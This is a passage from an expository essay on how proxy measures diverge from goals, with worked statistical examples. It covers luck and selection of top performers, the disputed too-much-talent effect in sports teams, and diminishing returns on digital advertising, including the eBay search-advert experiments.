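The same thing can happen without any feedback between rounds. Suppose skill follows a standard normal distribution and a person's result is skill plus luck. Nine people in ten are steady, and their luck has a standard deviation of 0.5. The rest are volatile, and their luck has a standard deviation of 3. The two groups are equally skilled on average.

Within a group, the expected skill at a result x is x/(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of luck in that group. This is 0.8x for a steady person and 0.1x for a volatile one, and both are ordinary regressional effects. If we don't know a person's group, the estimate is a weighted average of the two, where the weights are each group's share of the people with that result, as in the height calculation. The odds that the person is volatile are 0.039 · exp(0.35x²), which grows very quickly with x.

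| Result | Share volatile | Expected skill if steady | Expected skill if volatile | Expected skill, group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| 2.5 | 26% | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 48% | 2.40 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 91% | 3.20 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 5 | over 99% | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 8 | over 99% | 6.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Expected skill peaks at a result of about 2.5. At twice that result, expected skill is two-thirds lower. It then rises again at the slow rate of the volatile group, but does not return to 1.55 until the result reaches 15.5, which almost nobody achieves.

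Stronger selection therefore makes the choice worse. The best of 10 people typically has a result of about 1.9, which corresponds to an expected skill of 1.36, while the best of 1,000 typically has a result of about 7.8, which corresponds to an expected skill of only 0.78. An employer who hired the candidate with the best record would tend to get a less skilled person from 1,000 candidates than from 10.

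### When the reversal occurs

The volatile group has to produce most of the highest results, but it can be small. If one person in a thousand is volatile, the turning point moves from 2.5 to about 4.1. Around one person in 4,500 has a result that high, so someone choosing among a few dozen people would probably never encounter the problem.

The volatile people must also be less skilled, on average, than steady people *with the same result*. They will be if the two groups are equally skilled on average, and they can be even if the volatile group has an advantage. If its average skill is 1.5 standard deviations higher, expected skill still falls, from about 1.98 at a result of 3 to about 1.83 at a result of 4. An advantage of 2.25 removes the fall. In practice, the volatile group may well be the less skilled one. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes James March's 1991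 model of competition, in which firms' results differ in both average and variance. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its average. Weak firms then have good reason to gamble, since they could not come first any other way.

Finally, differences in skill have to be small compared with differences in luck. Liu and Tsay give this as the condition behind the 2012 result and suggest that it may often hold because people who have all passed the same rounds of selection tend to have similar skill. If the two skill levels in the fifty-round game are 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.5 and 0.6, 99.8 per cent of the perfect scorers have the higher skill, so their dependence can be ignored when judging their skill.

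This change in regime is easier to foresee than the failure of height, because volatile people behave differently at every level. An analyst who measured the same people several times would see that some people's results varied widely, even if none were extreme.

### A dip in the middle

In later work the reversal moved away from the top. Denrell and Liu (2021), in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, model two products that cost the same. Customers arrive one at a time and care about each product's quality q and its current market share m. The chance that the next customer picks product 1 is

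1 / (1 + exp(−a(q₁ − q₂) − 2b(m₁ − 0.5))),

where a is the weight on quality and b the weight on popularity. If the products are equally good and each has half the market, one extra percentage point of share raises the chance of being chosen by b/2 points. When b is above 2, a small lead therefore tends to grow, and early luck can push a product towards either a high or a low share.

Quality still affects where the product ends up. When a = 1, b = 2.5 and the second product's quality is 0.5, a good product (quality 0.65) with bad early luck can settle at about 30 per cent of the market, while a poor one (quality 0.35) with good early luck can settle at about 70 per cent. A share of 70 per cent is then a worse sign than a share of 30 per cent, because a very good product with that much early luck would have done better. The very highest shares again belong to the best products. Denrell and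 Liu prove that in the long run this dip occurs whenever b exceeds 2, for any continuous distribution of quality between 0 and 1 and any positive weight on quality.

Here the best performer is still the best bet despite strong reinforcement, because b is the same for everyone. Liu and Tsay, using a similar model with ten competing items, find that quality dips at middling levels of success when b is fixed at 4. When they instead draw b for each item from an exponential distribution, so that it varies widely, the dip moves to the highest levels of success. Strong luck alone makes success a noisier guide to quality or produces a dip partway up. The most successful are the wrong choice only if luck matters much more for some than for others and the judge doesn't know for whom.

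Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, show that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a surprise hit, can indicate poor forecasting ability. This is probably because someone who often makes wild predictions will be right about more of the surprises but wrong about much else. Similarly, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) find that the average skill of those who survive repeated selection first rises and then falls.

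### Evidence from charts, films and citations

The most direct field evidence that the highest results can indicate less skill than slightly lower ones comes from pop music. Liu and Tsay describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard Hot 100 between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked, on average, no higher than 40 to 45. Acts that reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted position for their next single, and Liu and Tsay conclude that record labels should try to sign those acts rather than the ones in the top 20.

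The bigger hits had weaker successors, even though fame from a big hit should help the next single. But the next single's chart position is another result, not a measure of skill. Novelty songs could also produce the pattern. A comic record may reach number one because its joke works once, and the weaker successor would then be due more to the kind of song than to feedback from early luck.

Liu and Tsay's other example is a study in which cognitive ability rises with earnings up to a threshold, above which the highest earners score lower on average. This fits the model, but cognitive ability is only part of what makes someone good at a job. The highest earners could have more of some other skill the tests do not measure.

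Denrell and Liu illustrate the dip in the middle by comparing cinema sales with average ratings on the Internet Movie Database. Among action and adventure films, ratings first rise with sales, then fall, and then rise again. Studios put large budgets into a few of these films and open them in many cinemas, which guarantees that a mediocre blockbuster outsells a good film with little backing. Dramas open in far fewer cinemas, and their ratings show no dip. This difference between genres makes the explanation more credible, though people who see a heavily advertised film may also rate it differently from those who seek out a small one.

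Liu and Tsay's evidence on academic citations is weaker. They showed academics pairs of papers and asked which was better, collecting 6,254 votes from 680 people in management and 3,524 from 943 in psychology. Papers with more citations generally got more votes, with a correlation of 0.44 in management and 0.37 in psychology, and the most cited papers did well in both fields. In management the votes dipped for papers with 250 to 400 citations, and in psychology they were roughly level across the middle. Each field had only 64 papers, so few can have fallen in that range. Liu and Tsay built their model after seeing the pattern, and they acknowledge that voters may have recognised famous names without knowing the papers.

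A direct test of the 2012 model would need to measure how much luck matters for each act, film or paper, and none of these studies does that. Experiments can show, though, that early success due to luck leads to more success. Denrell and Liu cite a music website run by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, on which eight separate groups of visitors could download the same 48 songs. One song of middling quality became the most popular in one group, where it happened to be popular early. Other experiments have found smaller effects.

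### Are top performers skilled anyway?

One objection is that people at the top are usually very good, and online poker supplies some evidence for this. *Beyond Chance?* compares how players who had ranked in the best and worst 1 per cent did in later hands. Over a few hands the two groups were almost level. After 1,471 hands the past winners were ahead 75 per cent of the time, so their earlier success was not all luck. It took 2,139 hands to reach the same figure when the ranking used a more standard measure of performance.

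Denrell and Liu's argument is compatible with this. In the fifty-round game, 67 per cent of the perfect scorers have the higher skill, compared with half of all players, so perfect scorers are also better than average. In the model, players with 33 wins are better still. Testing that in poker would require comparing the best 1 per cent of players with those slightly below them, not with the worst 1 per cent.

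*Theory of aces* estimates the skill of fighter pilots from their victories and defeats. It concludes that Manfred von Richthofen, the most successful pilot of the First World War, was most likely only in the top 27 per cent by skill. This is far lower than his record suggests, but the gap is a regressional effect, not a reversal. The model gives each pilot a fixed chance r of losing any fight, so the chance of winning n fights in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. A longer run of victories always lowers the estimate of r, so Richthofen's estimated skill is still higher than that of a pilot with fewer victories and the same number of defeats.

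The best choice also depends on what the judge wants. Someone betting on the fifty-first round of the game should choose a perfect scorer, who will almost certainly have a high w and at least a 95 per cent chance of winning again. The players with 33 wins are the better choice only if the game starts over, as it may when a person changes employer and leaves behind the reputation or resources that kept the streak going. In a student project outline, *Exceptional Performance*, Denrell and Liu suggest learning from Fernando Alonso, who finished second in the 2012 Formula One season in what they call an inferior car. A rival team would be hiring only the driver, but a fan betting on the next race should also consider the car.

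People probably do not make enough allowance for luck of either kind. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports experiments in which people attributed success and failure too strongly to skill or effort. Better information would help more than a general suspicion of success. In the fifty-round game, a player with w = 0 switches between winning and losing about 24 times on average, and a player with w = 0.9 only about twice. A judge who sees the whole sequence can therefore usually tell which kind of player has 33 wins, and can then prefer the highest total among players of the same kind. A perfect record has no switches, which strongly suggests a high w.

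## Star players and team results: a disputed reversal

In this case, the goal G is a team's results, and the proxy M is the share of its players who count as top players. In 2014 a group of psychologists claimed that adding top players helps only up to a point, after which each additional one makes the team's results worse. Larger sets of basketball and football records have since shown that the benefit levels off at most. The dispute shows how hard it is to establish a reversal from data.

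### The too-much-talent studies

In *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*, Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) first asked what ordinary people expect. Participants predicted how well a firm would do if 10 per cent of its employees were top talent, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. Their predictions rose with each increase. Another group picked an imaginary football team and gave nearly ten of the eleven places to stars.

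The psychologists instead argued that stars compete for status within a team, and that a player who is busy defending his rank passes and helps less. They expected this to hurt football and basketball teams, whose players depend on each other, but not baseball teams, whose players mostly act one at a time. If they were right, this would be a change in regime, because the conflict would arise only once a team had many stars.

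They tested the idea on three sets of records:

- Football: 415 records of national teams from the qualifying periods for the 2010 and 2014 World Cups. A top player was one under contract to one of the world's highest-earning clubs, and the result was the team's average FIFA ranking points.
- Basketball: 297 NBA team-seasons between 2002 and 2012. A top player was in the top third of the league by estimated wins added, a statistic for how many more games a team wins with him than with a replacement. The result was the percentage of games won.
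- Baseball: 300 major-league team-seasons from the same years, with a similar statistic and the same measure of results.

For each sport they fitted a quadratic curve, G = b₀ + b₁M + b₂M², usually with control variables such as squad size. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the curve rises to a peak at M = −b₁/(2b₂) and then falls. (The football curve describes the logarithm of the points, which leaves the peak in the same place.)

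| Sport | Average share of top players (standard deviation) | b₁ | b₂ | Fitted peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 7% (16) | 5.95 | −4.98 | 60% |
| Basketball | 34% (11) | 1.61 | −1.83 | 44% |
| Baseball | 34% (11) | 0.70 | −0.42 | 83% |

The football row comes from the version without control variables, because the paper's table for the full version lists the same number for b₁ and b₀, presumably by mistake. The squared term was statistically significant in football and basketball but not in baseball. The basketball peak is not very stable. It moves to 51 per cent without the control variables and to 40 per cent without 22 outliers.

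Swaab and colleagues also tested their explanation that stars hurt a team by disrupting its coordination. They measured coordination in basketball by assists, the share of shots that went in, and defensive rebounds. Adding this measure to the regression shrank the squared term from −1.83 to −1.23, which they took as evidence for their explanation. But their fitted curve for coordination peaks at a talent share of 59 per cent. Between 44 and 59 per cent, the fitted win percentage is already falling while fitted coordination is still rising, so a loss of coordination cannot explain that part of the decline.

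The contrast with baseball is also weaker than it looks. Win percentages vary about twice as much in basketball, so the same curve would have a larger squared term there. Dividing by each sport's standard deviation of win percentage gives squared terms of −12.2 for basketball (standard error 3.7) and −6.0 for baseball (standard error 3.0), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why a significant squared term is not enough

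If results rise steeply at first and then level off, the best-fitting parabola must curve downwards to follow them, and because a parabola always bends the same way, it eventually falls.

Suppose the goal G equals the proxy M up to 5 and stays at 5 beyond that. An analyst observes G at every whole-number value of M from 0 to 10 and fits a quadratic by least squares. The fitted curve, G = −0.17 + 1.37M − 0.087M², peaks at M = 7.9.

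| Proxy M | True goal | Fitted quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.92 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.92 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.22 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.83 |

The fitted curve falls after 7.9, although the goal never does. The error persists when the data are noisy. With ten teams at each value and results that scatter around the true goal with a standard deviation of 1, the squared term is still highly significant, typically about eight standard errors below zero. Even if the goal kept rising by 0.1 per unit beyond 5, the fitted curve would peak at 8.5.

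Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, two psychology researchers, raised this problem on the blog Data Colada in 2014, using the talent paper as their main example. They had reviewed about a dozen papers on U-shaped relations in economics and psychology, and all of them relied on the quadratic. The practice has continued, and a later Data Colada post criticises a paper that used a quadratic to relate AI involvement in a task to creativity.

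### The two-lines test

Simonsohn developed an alternative that does not assume a parabola. It tests directly whether the goal rises with the proxy at low values and falls at high ones. Simonsohn (2018), in *Two Lines*, is the journal version, and Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, is a shorter account on the blog. The test has three steps:

1. Choose a break point that separates low proxy values from high ones.
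2. Fit one straight line to the data below the break and another to the data above it, without requiring them to meet.
3. Conclude that there is a reversal only if the slopes have opposite signs and each differs significantly from zero.

Each regression line estimates the average slope over its part of the range, even if the true relation there is curved, so neither line has to fit the data well. If the lines had to meet, each slope would depend partly on data from the other side and would no longer estimate that average. In the flattening example, a line through the 50 teams at values 6 to 10 has an expected slope of zero and a standard error of 0.1, so the test would rarely report a reversal.

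The first step, choosing where to split the data, is the hardest. In 2014 Nelson and Simonsohn split the data at the quadratic's peak, but when Simonsohn later compared several methods, this one was the least likely to detect a real U shape. He replaced it with a procedure he calls "Robin Hood". It fits a flexible curve, finds the flat region around the curve's peak and sets a provisional break in the middle of that region. It then moves the break so that the line with the weaker evidence gains observations from the other.

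In his simulations, the quadratic often indicated a U shape where none existed. The false-positive rate was 100 per cent for some realistic data in which the goal follows the logarithm of the proxy and so never stops rising. In other cases, the quadratic never detected a real U shape, however large the sample.

Soon after the blog post appeared, a reader named Yair Heller sent Simonsohn an example in which the two-lines test gave false positives about 20 per cent of the time, though the intended maximum was 5 per cent. In his example, the true relation became flat, and the data were noisier in one segment than in the other. Simonsohn fixed the problem by using robust standard errors, which do not assume the same amount of noise everywhere.

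A more general worry is that the method uses the same data to choose the break and to test the slopes. *Calibrating p-values in ‘flexible’ piecewise regression models* (2014) warns that searching for the best-fitting break raises the false-positive rate in a related method. Simonsohn's defence is that his simulations include the search. In simulated data with no U shape, Quent (2021) found that the lowest point of the flexible curve was often at the very edge of the data, which left too few observations on one side for a meaningful line, so he restricted the search to the middle 80 per cent.

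### Applying the test to the NBA

Swaab and colleagues ran the 2014 version of the test on their own data and let Data Colada publish the results. In basketball the second slope was negative and significant (p = .026), meaning that a slope at least that far from zero would occur 2.6% of the time if the true slope were zero. In football the second slope was not significant (p = .53), and in baseball there was no sign of a reversal.

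The statistician Andrew Gelman questions the basketball result in *Should this paper in Psychological Science be retracted?* (2016). He reports that the talent measure in the paper's main text showed no significant decline, and that a significant decline appeared only with a different measure from the supplement. His post begins with an email from a reader, Jeremy Koster, who wondered which football teams consisted entirely of elite players. The average share of elite players was 7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 16, so few teams could have reached even 50 per cent. Gelman redrew the fitted football curve from 0 to 50 per cent, and it did not fall anywhere in that range.

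In their reply, the original team accepted that their strongest claim, that more talent can make results worse, "may not be as robust as we initially thought". They argued that it would still matter if the gains from talent only leveled off, because star players cost more than average ones. That is a fair point about budgets, but as Gelman noted, the ordinary people in their survey had already expected the gains to shrink, and the paper's supposed new finding was that they were wrong.

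Gula, Vaci and Alexandrowicz (2021), in *Never too much*, rebuilt the ten-season NBA data and extended it to 64 seasons, from 1955–56 to 2018–19. In the ten seasons they again found a significant squared term and a fitted peak at 52 per cent, but only 27 of the 297 teams were beyond it. The slope after Simonsohn's break point was close to zero. In the 64 seasons, the squared term was still significant, but the peak moved to 62 per cent and the slope after the break point was clearly positive. They also tried other definitions of top talent, other measures of player skill, the control variables and separate periods of NBA history, and found little evidence of a reversal in any of them. A logarithmic curve, which keeps rising but more and more slowly, usually fitted better than the quadratic.

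The ten-season result is weaker evidence against a reversal than it appears. The second slope of 0.09 has a p-value of .743, which implies a standard error of about 0.27. The true slope could be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.63, a range that includes both a decline and the slope of 0.61 found below the break. Also, a parabola that peaks at 52 per cent is as high at 43 per cent, where the second line starts, as at 61 per cent, so a line through that region would be nearly flat even if the parabola were correct.

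The longer record is more informative because only 13 of its 1,417 teams are beyond the fitted peak. Even if the quadratic is correct, results rise with talent over the range that contains 99 per cent of NBA teams.

### A later test in football

Long, Graf and Bilalić (2024), in *Never Too Much*, studied the question in club football, using 780 team-seasons from the top leagues of seven European countries between 2016–17 and 2021–22. They measured results by the share of available points each team won. They defined top players as those whose season rating on the statistics site FotMob was higher than that of a given percentage of players in their league. The table compares the second slopes from the two reanalyses, for teams above the break point.

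| Data | Top players | Break point | Slope above it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, 10 seasons | Top third | 43% | 0.09 | .743 |
| NBA, 64 seasons | Top third | 45% | 0.31 | .013 |
| Football leagues | Top 35% | 73% | 0.28 | .035 |
| Football leagues | Top 30% | 69% | 0.50 | below .001 |
| Football leagues | Top 25% | 62% | 0.29 | .003 |

With these three definitions, football results rose almost in a straight line. When Long and colleagues counted only the top 20, 15 or 10 per cent of players as stars, the gains shrank at high shares of stars, but the second slope remained positive. For the top 10 per cent, the quadratic curve peaked at a 63 per cent share of stars, and only six teams had a higher share.

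This analysis does not repeat the original football study, which used national teams. National squad players spend most of the season at different clubs and have less time to settle who leads, so conflict over status could be worse among them. Successful clubs can afford better coaches and facilities as well as better players, which would make the slope steeper than talent alone would.

Both reanalyses also share a weakness: they identify top players from statistics for the same season in which they measure the team's results. Suppose a team signs too many stars and they get in each other's way. Their ratings drop, and some of them no longer count as top players. The team then appears in the data as one with moderate talent and poor results, which hides the harm done by having too many stars. FotMob's ratings reduce the effect of luck by drawing on measures such as the quality of a team's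 chances, but players also create fewer good chances if they don't work well together. The club contracts used in the original football study are less exposed to this problem, since they do not depend directly on how well the national team plays together, but that study has very few teams with a high share of stars.

### Too few teams at the top

No choice of test can make up for a shortage of extreme cases. The 27 NBA teams beyond the fitted peak of 52 per cent have talent shares of up to 64 per cent, and NBA win percentages scatter by about 14 points around the trend. If the 27 teams are spread evenly over that range, the slope of a line fitted to them has a standard error of about 0.78. To be statistically significant, the slope would have to be around −1.6, which means losing 13 more games in an 82-game season for every ten points of extra talent share. The fitted parabola falls only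 about a ninth as steeply there. Detecting a decline that small even half the time would take roughly 2,000 such teams, or more than 700 seasons at the rate of the ten seasons studied.

Lowering the break point puts more teams above it, but mixes teams past a possible turning point with teams that have not reached it. The slope above the break then averages both groups, so it can be positive even if results fall at the very top. A significant positive slope, like the one from 64 NBA seasons, therefore rules out a general decline above the break but not one that starts nearer the top.

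A manager who expects two stars to quarrel will probably avoid signing both, so the teams with many stars may be the ones best able to cope with them. As with the tallest basketball players, their results do not show how an average team would do with that many stars.

Within the range that professional teams reach, the evidence favours more talent. The gains shrink in the NBA, and in football when the definition of a star is strict, but they have not clearly turned into losses in either sport. Limited playing time could explain shrinking gains without any status conflict. The average NBA squad in the original study had 13 players, so a talent share of 44 per cent is between five and six stars. Only five players can be on court at once, so a sixth star has to take playing time from another. Nobody has shown what would happen to a team made entirely of stars, because such teams hardly exist.

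The evidence from workplaces is about status rather than talent. Swaab and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein, which found that a high proportion of high-status members can hurt a financial research team's performance. They also cite work on poultry, in which putting too many dominant, productive hens in one colony led to fighting and fewer eggs. They acknowledge that neither kind of study directly tests whether too much talent harms a team. An experiment could test this by creating the teams that managers avoid. One commenter on Gelman's post suggested an online video-game tournament in which organisers assign players to teams based on past performance.

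## Digital advertising spend and profit

The goal G is profit, and the proxy M is the amount a company spends on online adverts. Companies that spend more on adverts often sell more, so people come to treat a rising budget as a sign of growth. A larger budget does increase profit up to a point. Beyond that point, extra adverts still attract some customers, but they cost more than the company earns from those customers.

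Part of the link between advertising spend and sales comes from how firms set their budgets. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, point out that firms advertise more when demand is high, such as before holidays, and that some set the budget as a percentage of the previous quarter's revenue. Spend and sales would then move together even if the adverts had no effect. They also note that advertising platforms, publishers and analytics consultants all benefit from larger budgets.

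### Why returns diminish

The first adverts usually go to the people most likely to respond. *Marketing Mix Modeling in Lemonade* (2025), which describes an insurance company's own model, states that further spending has less effect because the campaign has already reached the relevant customers. Unless the company widens its audience, more money pays for showing the advert to the same people again.

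Prices also rise as a company buys more advertising, because platforms sell much of their space by auction and the company has to outbid more rivals. Waisman and Gordon expect the cost of reaching one more person to increase as a campaign reaches more of its target audience (*Multi-cell experiments for marginal treatment effect estimation of digital ads*, 2023).

Companies usually estimate these effects with a marketing mix model, a statistical model that relates total sales to the amount spent on each kind of advertising. Such a model needs a curve that rises and then levels off, and a common choice is the Hill function, which comes from pharmacology. Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina (2024), in *Your MMM is Broken*, report that the recent modelling software from Google and Meta uses it. For spend x, it is

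Hill(x) = 1 / (1 + (x/k)^(−s)) = x^s / (k^s + x^s).

The result is a share of the largest effect that advertising could have. It equals one half at x = k, so k is the spend that achieves half the maximum effect. The other constant, s, sets the curve's shape. If s is 1 or less, each extra unit of spend adds less than the one before. If s is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, and returns increase at first and then diminish. *Estimating Media Mix Models with Demand-Marketing Interactions* (2026) calls the slow start a "warming-up" phase.

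### Average and marginal return

Suppose a company's adverts bring in a gross margin (revenue minus the cost of the goods sold) of

1,000,000x / (200,000 + x).

This is a Hill function with s = 1 and k = 200,000, multiplied by a maximum of 1,000,000. Profit is the gross margin minus the spend x. The average return is the gross margin divided by the spend. The marginal return is the gross margin from the last unit spent, which is the slope of the curve:

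200,000 × 1,000,000 / (200,000 + x)².

| Spend | Gross margin | Profit | Average return | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 333,300 | 233,300 | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| 247,200 | 552,800 | 305,600 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 500,000 | 714,300 | 214,300 | 1.43 | 0.41 |
| 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 833,300 | −166,700 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Profit is highest when the marginal return on spend equals 1, meaning the last unit spent just pays for itself. In this example, a spend of about 247,200 gives the maximum profit, about 305,600.

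A company that spends 500,000 is well past the turning point, but its average return is still 1.43. Its return on investment (ROI), which is the average return minus 1, is therefore 43 per cent. A manager who looks only at the average might ask for a bigger budget. But the last 100,000 added only about 47,600 to the gross margin, so the company lost more than half of that 100,000. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, describe the same problem with a general curve. Between the most profitable spend and the break-even spend, a firm is advertising too much even though its ROI is positive.

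In this example, sales never fall as advertising spend rises, but they level off. Doubling the spend from 800,000 to 1,600,000 adds only about 88,900 to the gross margin. Profit rises with spend at first and then falls, because the extra adverts eventually cost more than the gross margin they add.

One formula holds from the first unit of spend to the last, and customers do not start behaving differently at 247,200. A manager who assumed that every unit would return 3.33, the average up to 100,000, would therefore be making an error of model insufficiency. A change in regime would require something new to happen at high spend, such as the platform running out of people in the target audience and starting to show the adverts to people with no interest in the product.

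A company that starts small can also draw the wrong conclusion when the curve is S-shaped. With s = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, advertising loses money at any spend below about 41,700. A trial of 20,000 would lose about 10,100, and the company might give up on a campaign that would be very profitable at 300,000.

### The eBay experiments

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis ran their experiments at eBay, which advertised on more than 100 million search terms and combinations of terms. When somebody searched for one of these, a paid link to eBay could appear above or beside the ordinary results, and eBay paid if the person clicked it.

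The first test covered adverts shown on searches that included eBay's name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012 eBay stopped buying these adverts on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google. Clicks from Microsoft's search engine were 5.6 per cent lower afterwards, but much of that drop was seasonal. Compared with the other search engines, the loss was only about 0.5 per cent. People who had been clicking on the paid link clicked on the free one below it instead. eBay later switched off these adverts in 8 of Germany's 16 states and found no measurable effect on sales.

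The main test covered all the other search terms, such as "cell phone" or "used gibson les paul". eBay stopped these adverts on Google for 60 days in 68 of the 210 television market regions in the United States. The usual accounting credits an advert with anything a person buys within 24 hours of clicking on it, and by that measure sales in those regions fell by more than 72 per cent. But the adverts raised total sales by only an estimated 0.66 per cent, which was not significantly different from zero.

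Blake and colleagues converted this into an ROI of −63 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −124 to −3 per cent), meaning that each dollar of advertising brought in about 37 cents. When they instead related past revenue to past spending, as companies often do, they got an ROI of over 4,100 per cent, or over 1,600 per cent after allowing for differences between regions and dates.

The conclusion that the adverts lost money is less certain than the interval suggests. eBay would not release its actual spending, so the calculation uses a public estimate of 51 million dollars a year and treats it as exact. If the true figure were 5 per cent lower, the top of the interval would be about +2 per cent. The ROI estimate also covers only short-term returns, and a new customer may keep buying for years. Neither uncertainty is nearly large enough to make an ROI of 1,600 per cent plausible.

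eBay is also an unusually well-known company. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes later work by Simonov, Nosko and Rao, who found that the result for searches on a company's own name did not hold in the same way for most other online retailers. If those retailers stop buying such adverts, competitors can buy them and take some of the customers. Blake and colleagues saw no competitors do this after eBay stopped.

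### People who would have bought anyway

The adverts brought in more new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. They had almost no effect on people who bought more often, but most of the advertising spending went on those people, because they clicked on the adverts on their way to purchases they would have made anyway.

This is a failure of causal attribution, not saturation. The accounting credits an advert with every purchase that follows a click, even if the customer would have bought anyway, so it can be wrong at any level of spend.

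A platform that shows adverts to the likeliest buyers first may spend money on people who would have bought anyway. Suppose a company has 1,000 regular customers, of whom 500 will buy this month with or without an advert. It also has 1,000 occasional visitors, of whom 20 would buy without an advert and 50 would buy with one. The platform would spend the first half of the budget on the regulars, adding no sales, and the second half on the occasional visitors, adding 30.

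| | Purchases credited to adverts | Extra purchases |
|---|---|---|
| First half of budget (regulars) | 500 | 0 |
| Second half of budget (occasional visitors) | 50 | 30 |

The credited purchases appear to show severe saturation, so a manager who trusted them would cut the second half of the budget and lose all 30 of the extra purchases. Returns diminish from the start only if the adverts first reach the people whose behaviour they change most.

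Switching adverts off at several levels of spend can show whether the problem is saturation or adverts reaching people who would have bought anyway. With saturation, the company should lose many sales per unit of spend saved when spend is low, and fewer when it is high. If the adverts are reaching people who would have bought anyway, the loss per unit may be small at every level.

eBay switched its adverts off only from its usual level, so its result fits more than one explanation. Blake and colleagues suspect that much of what well-known brands spend online is "beyond the peak of its efficacy", but the test does not show that eBay's spending had a profitable peak. Suppose 51 million dollars of adverts brought in 18.9 million, and the response follows a Hill function with s = 1. If k is 5 million, the best spend is about 5.2 million, and eBay should have cut its budget by nine-tenths. If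 k is 100 million, even the first dollar brings in only 56 cents, and eBay should have stopped altogether. Both curves pass through the same measured point.

The different responses of new and regular users suggest a third option, showing the adverts only to people who seldom or never buy from eBay. If the platform allowed this, a smaller budget could be profitable even if the same budget spent in the old way was not.

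### Seeing the same advert again

Sales could start to fall if people became annoyed at seeing an ad repeatedly. The evidence for this is weak, and much of it concerns clicks rather than sales. *A gradual approach for maximising user conversion without compromising experience* (2019) cites work by Chatterjee and colleagues in which the share of people clicking on a banner usually fell after the first showing and fell again after the third.

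Total clicks can keep rising while the click rate falls. If 1,000 people see an advert three times, and 10 click the first time, 6 the second and 3 the third, the total is 19 clicks. The third showing adds fewer clicks than the first, but it reduces profit only if it costs more than those 3 clicks are worth. People may also remember an advert without clicking on it, and the same source reports that repeated showings can improve brand recognition.

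There also doesn't seem to be one number of showings after which an advert stops working. *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* (2019) reports that reviews of the research find the best number hard to determine because it depends on so many conditions. Large observational studies of online adverts find that some wear out much sooner than others, and in one laboratory experiment high-quality adverts did not wear out at all.

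Experiments on purchases give some support to repeating ads. Lewis and Rao cite work by Johnson, Lewis and Reiley that varied the amount of advertising per person. The same three researchers wrote a 2014 working paper titled *Location, Location, Location: Repetition and Proximity Increase Advertising Effectiveness*. Extra showings that increase sales may still be unprofitable, because the advertiser has to pay for them.

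### How imprecise the measurements are

Advertisers often cannot tell a profitable campaign from a losing one, even with a well-run experiment. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 randomised experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together cost 2.8 million dollars. Most involved hundreds of thousands or millions of people. The median standard error of the ROI was 26 percentage points, which gives a confidence interval about 100 points wide. If such a campaign had a true ROI of 43 per cent, the same as that of the company spending 500,000, a typical interval would run from about −8 to 94 per cent.

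The return on advertising is hard to measure because adverts are cheap and purchases are irregular. Lewis and Rao describe a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. During the campaign, the average person spends 7 dollars with the retailer, with a standard deviation of 75 dollars, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. With a gross margin of 50 per cent, the campaign needs to raise sales by only 35 cents per person to earn an ROI of 25 per cent. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish an ROI of 50 per cent from one of zero.

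Finding the turning point is harder still, since it requires the marginal return. A company would have to compare two levels of spend, and the difference in cost between them is smaller than the cost of the whole campaign, while sales vary as much as ever. Lewis and Rao show that the variance of the estimate is

(m/Δc)² × variance of the estimated difference in sales,

where m is the gross margin and Δc is the difference in cost per person. Halving the difference in cost therefore doubles the standard error.

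For the typical campaign with a million people in each group, the standard error of the average return is about 0.38. If the company instead compares spending 14 cents per person with spending 15.4 cents, a 10 per cent increase, the standard error of the marginal return is about 3.8, which is too large to distinguish a marginal return of 0.41 from one of 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would require more than 700 million people, about twice the population of the United States.

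The effects of larger changes in spend are easier to measure, but they locate the turning point less exactly. In the worked example, doubling the spend from 250,000 to 500,000 returns an average of 0.63 per extra unit spent. A company that measured this accurately would know that the increase as a whole had lost money, but not whether a smaller increase would have been profitable.

### Why past spending says little about higher spending

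Companies have years of spending and sales records, and fitting a curve to them costs far less than running an experiment. But different curves can be nearly identical over the range of spending a company has tried and still diverge widely beyond it. Dew and colleagues note that different values of k and s in the Hill function can give nearly the same curve over a limited range.

This can also happen with s fixed at 1. Suppose the company in the worked example has only spent between 50,000 and 100,000. The table compares its true curve with one in which k is 400,000 and the maximum gross margin is 1,730,000.

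| Spend | True gross margin | Gross margin on the other curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200,000 | 192,200 |
| 75,000 | 272,700 | 273,200 |
| 100,000 | 333,300 | 346,000 |
| 500,000 | 714,300 | 961,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 833,300 | 1,235,700 |

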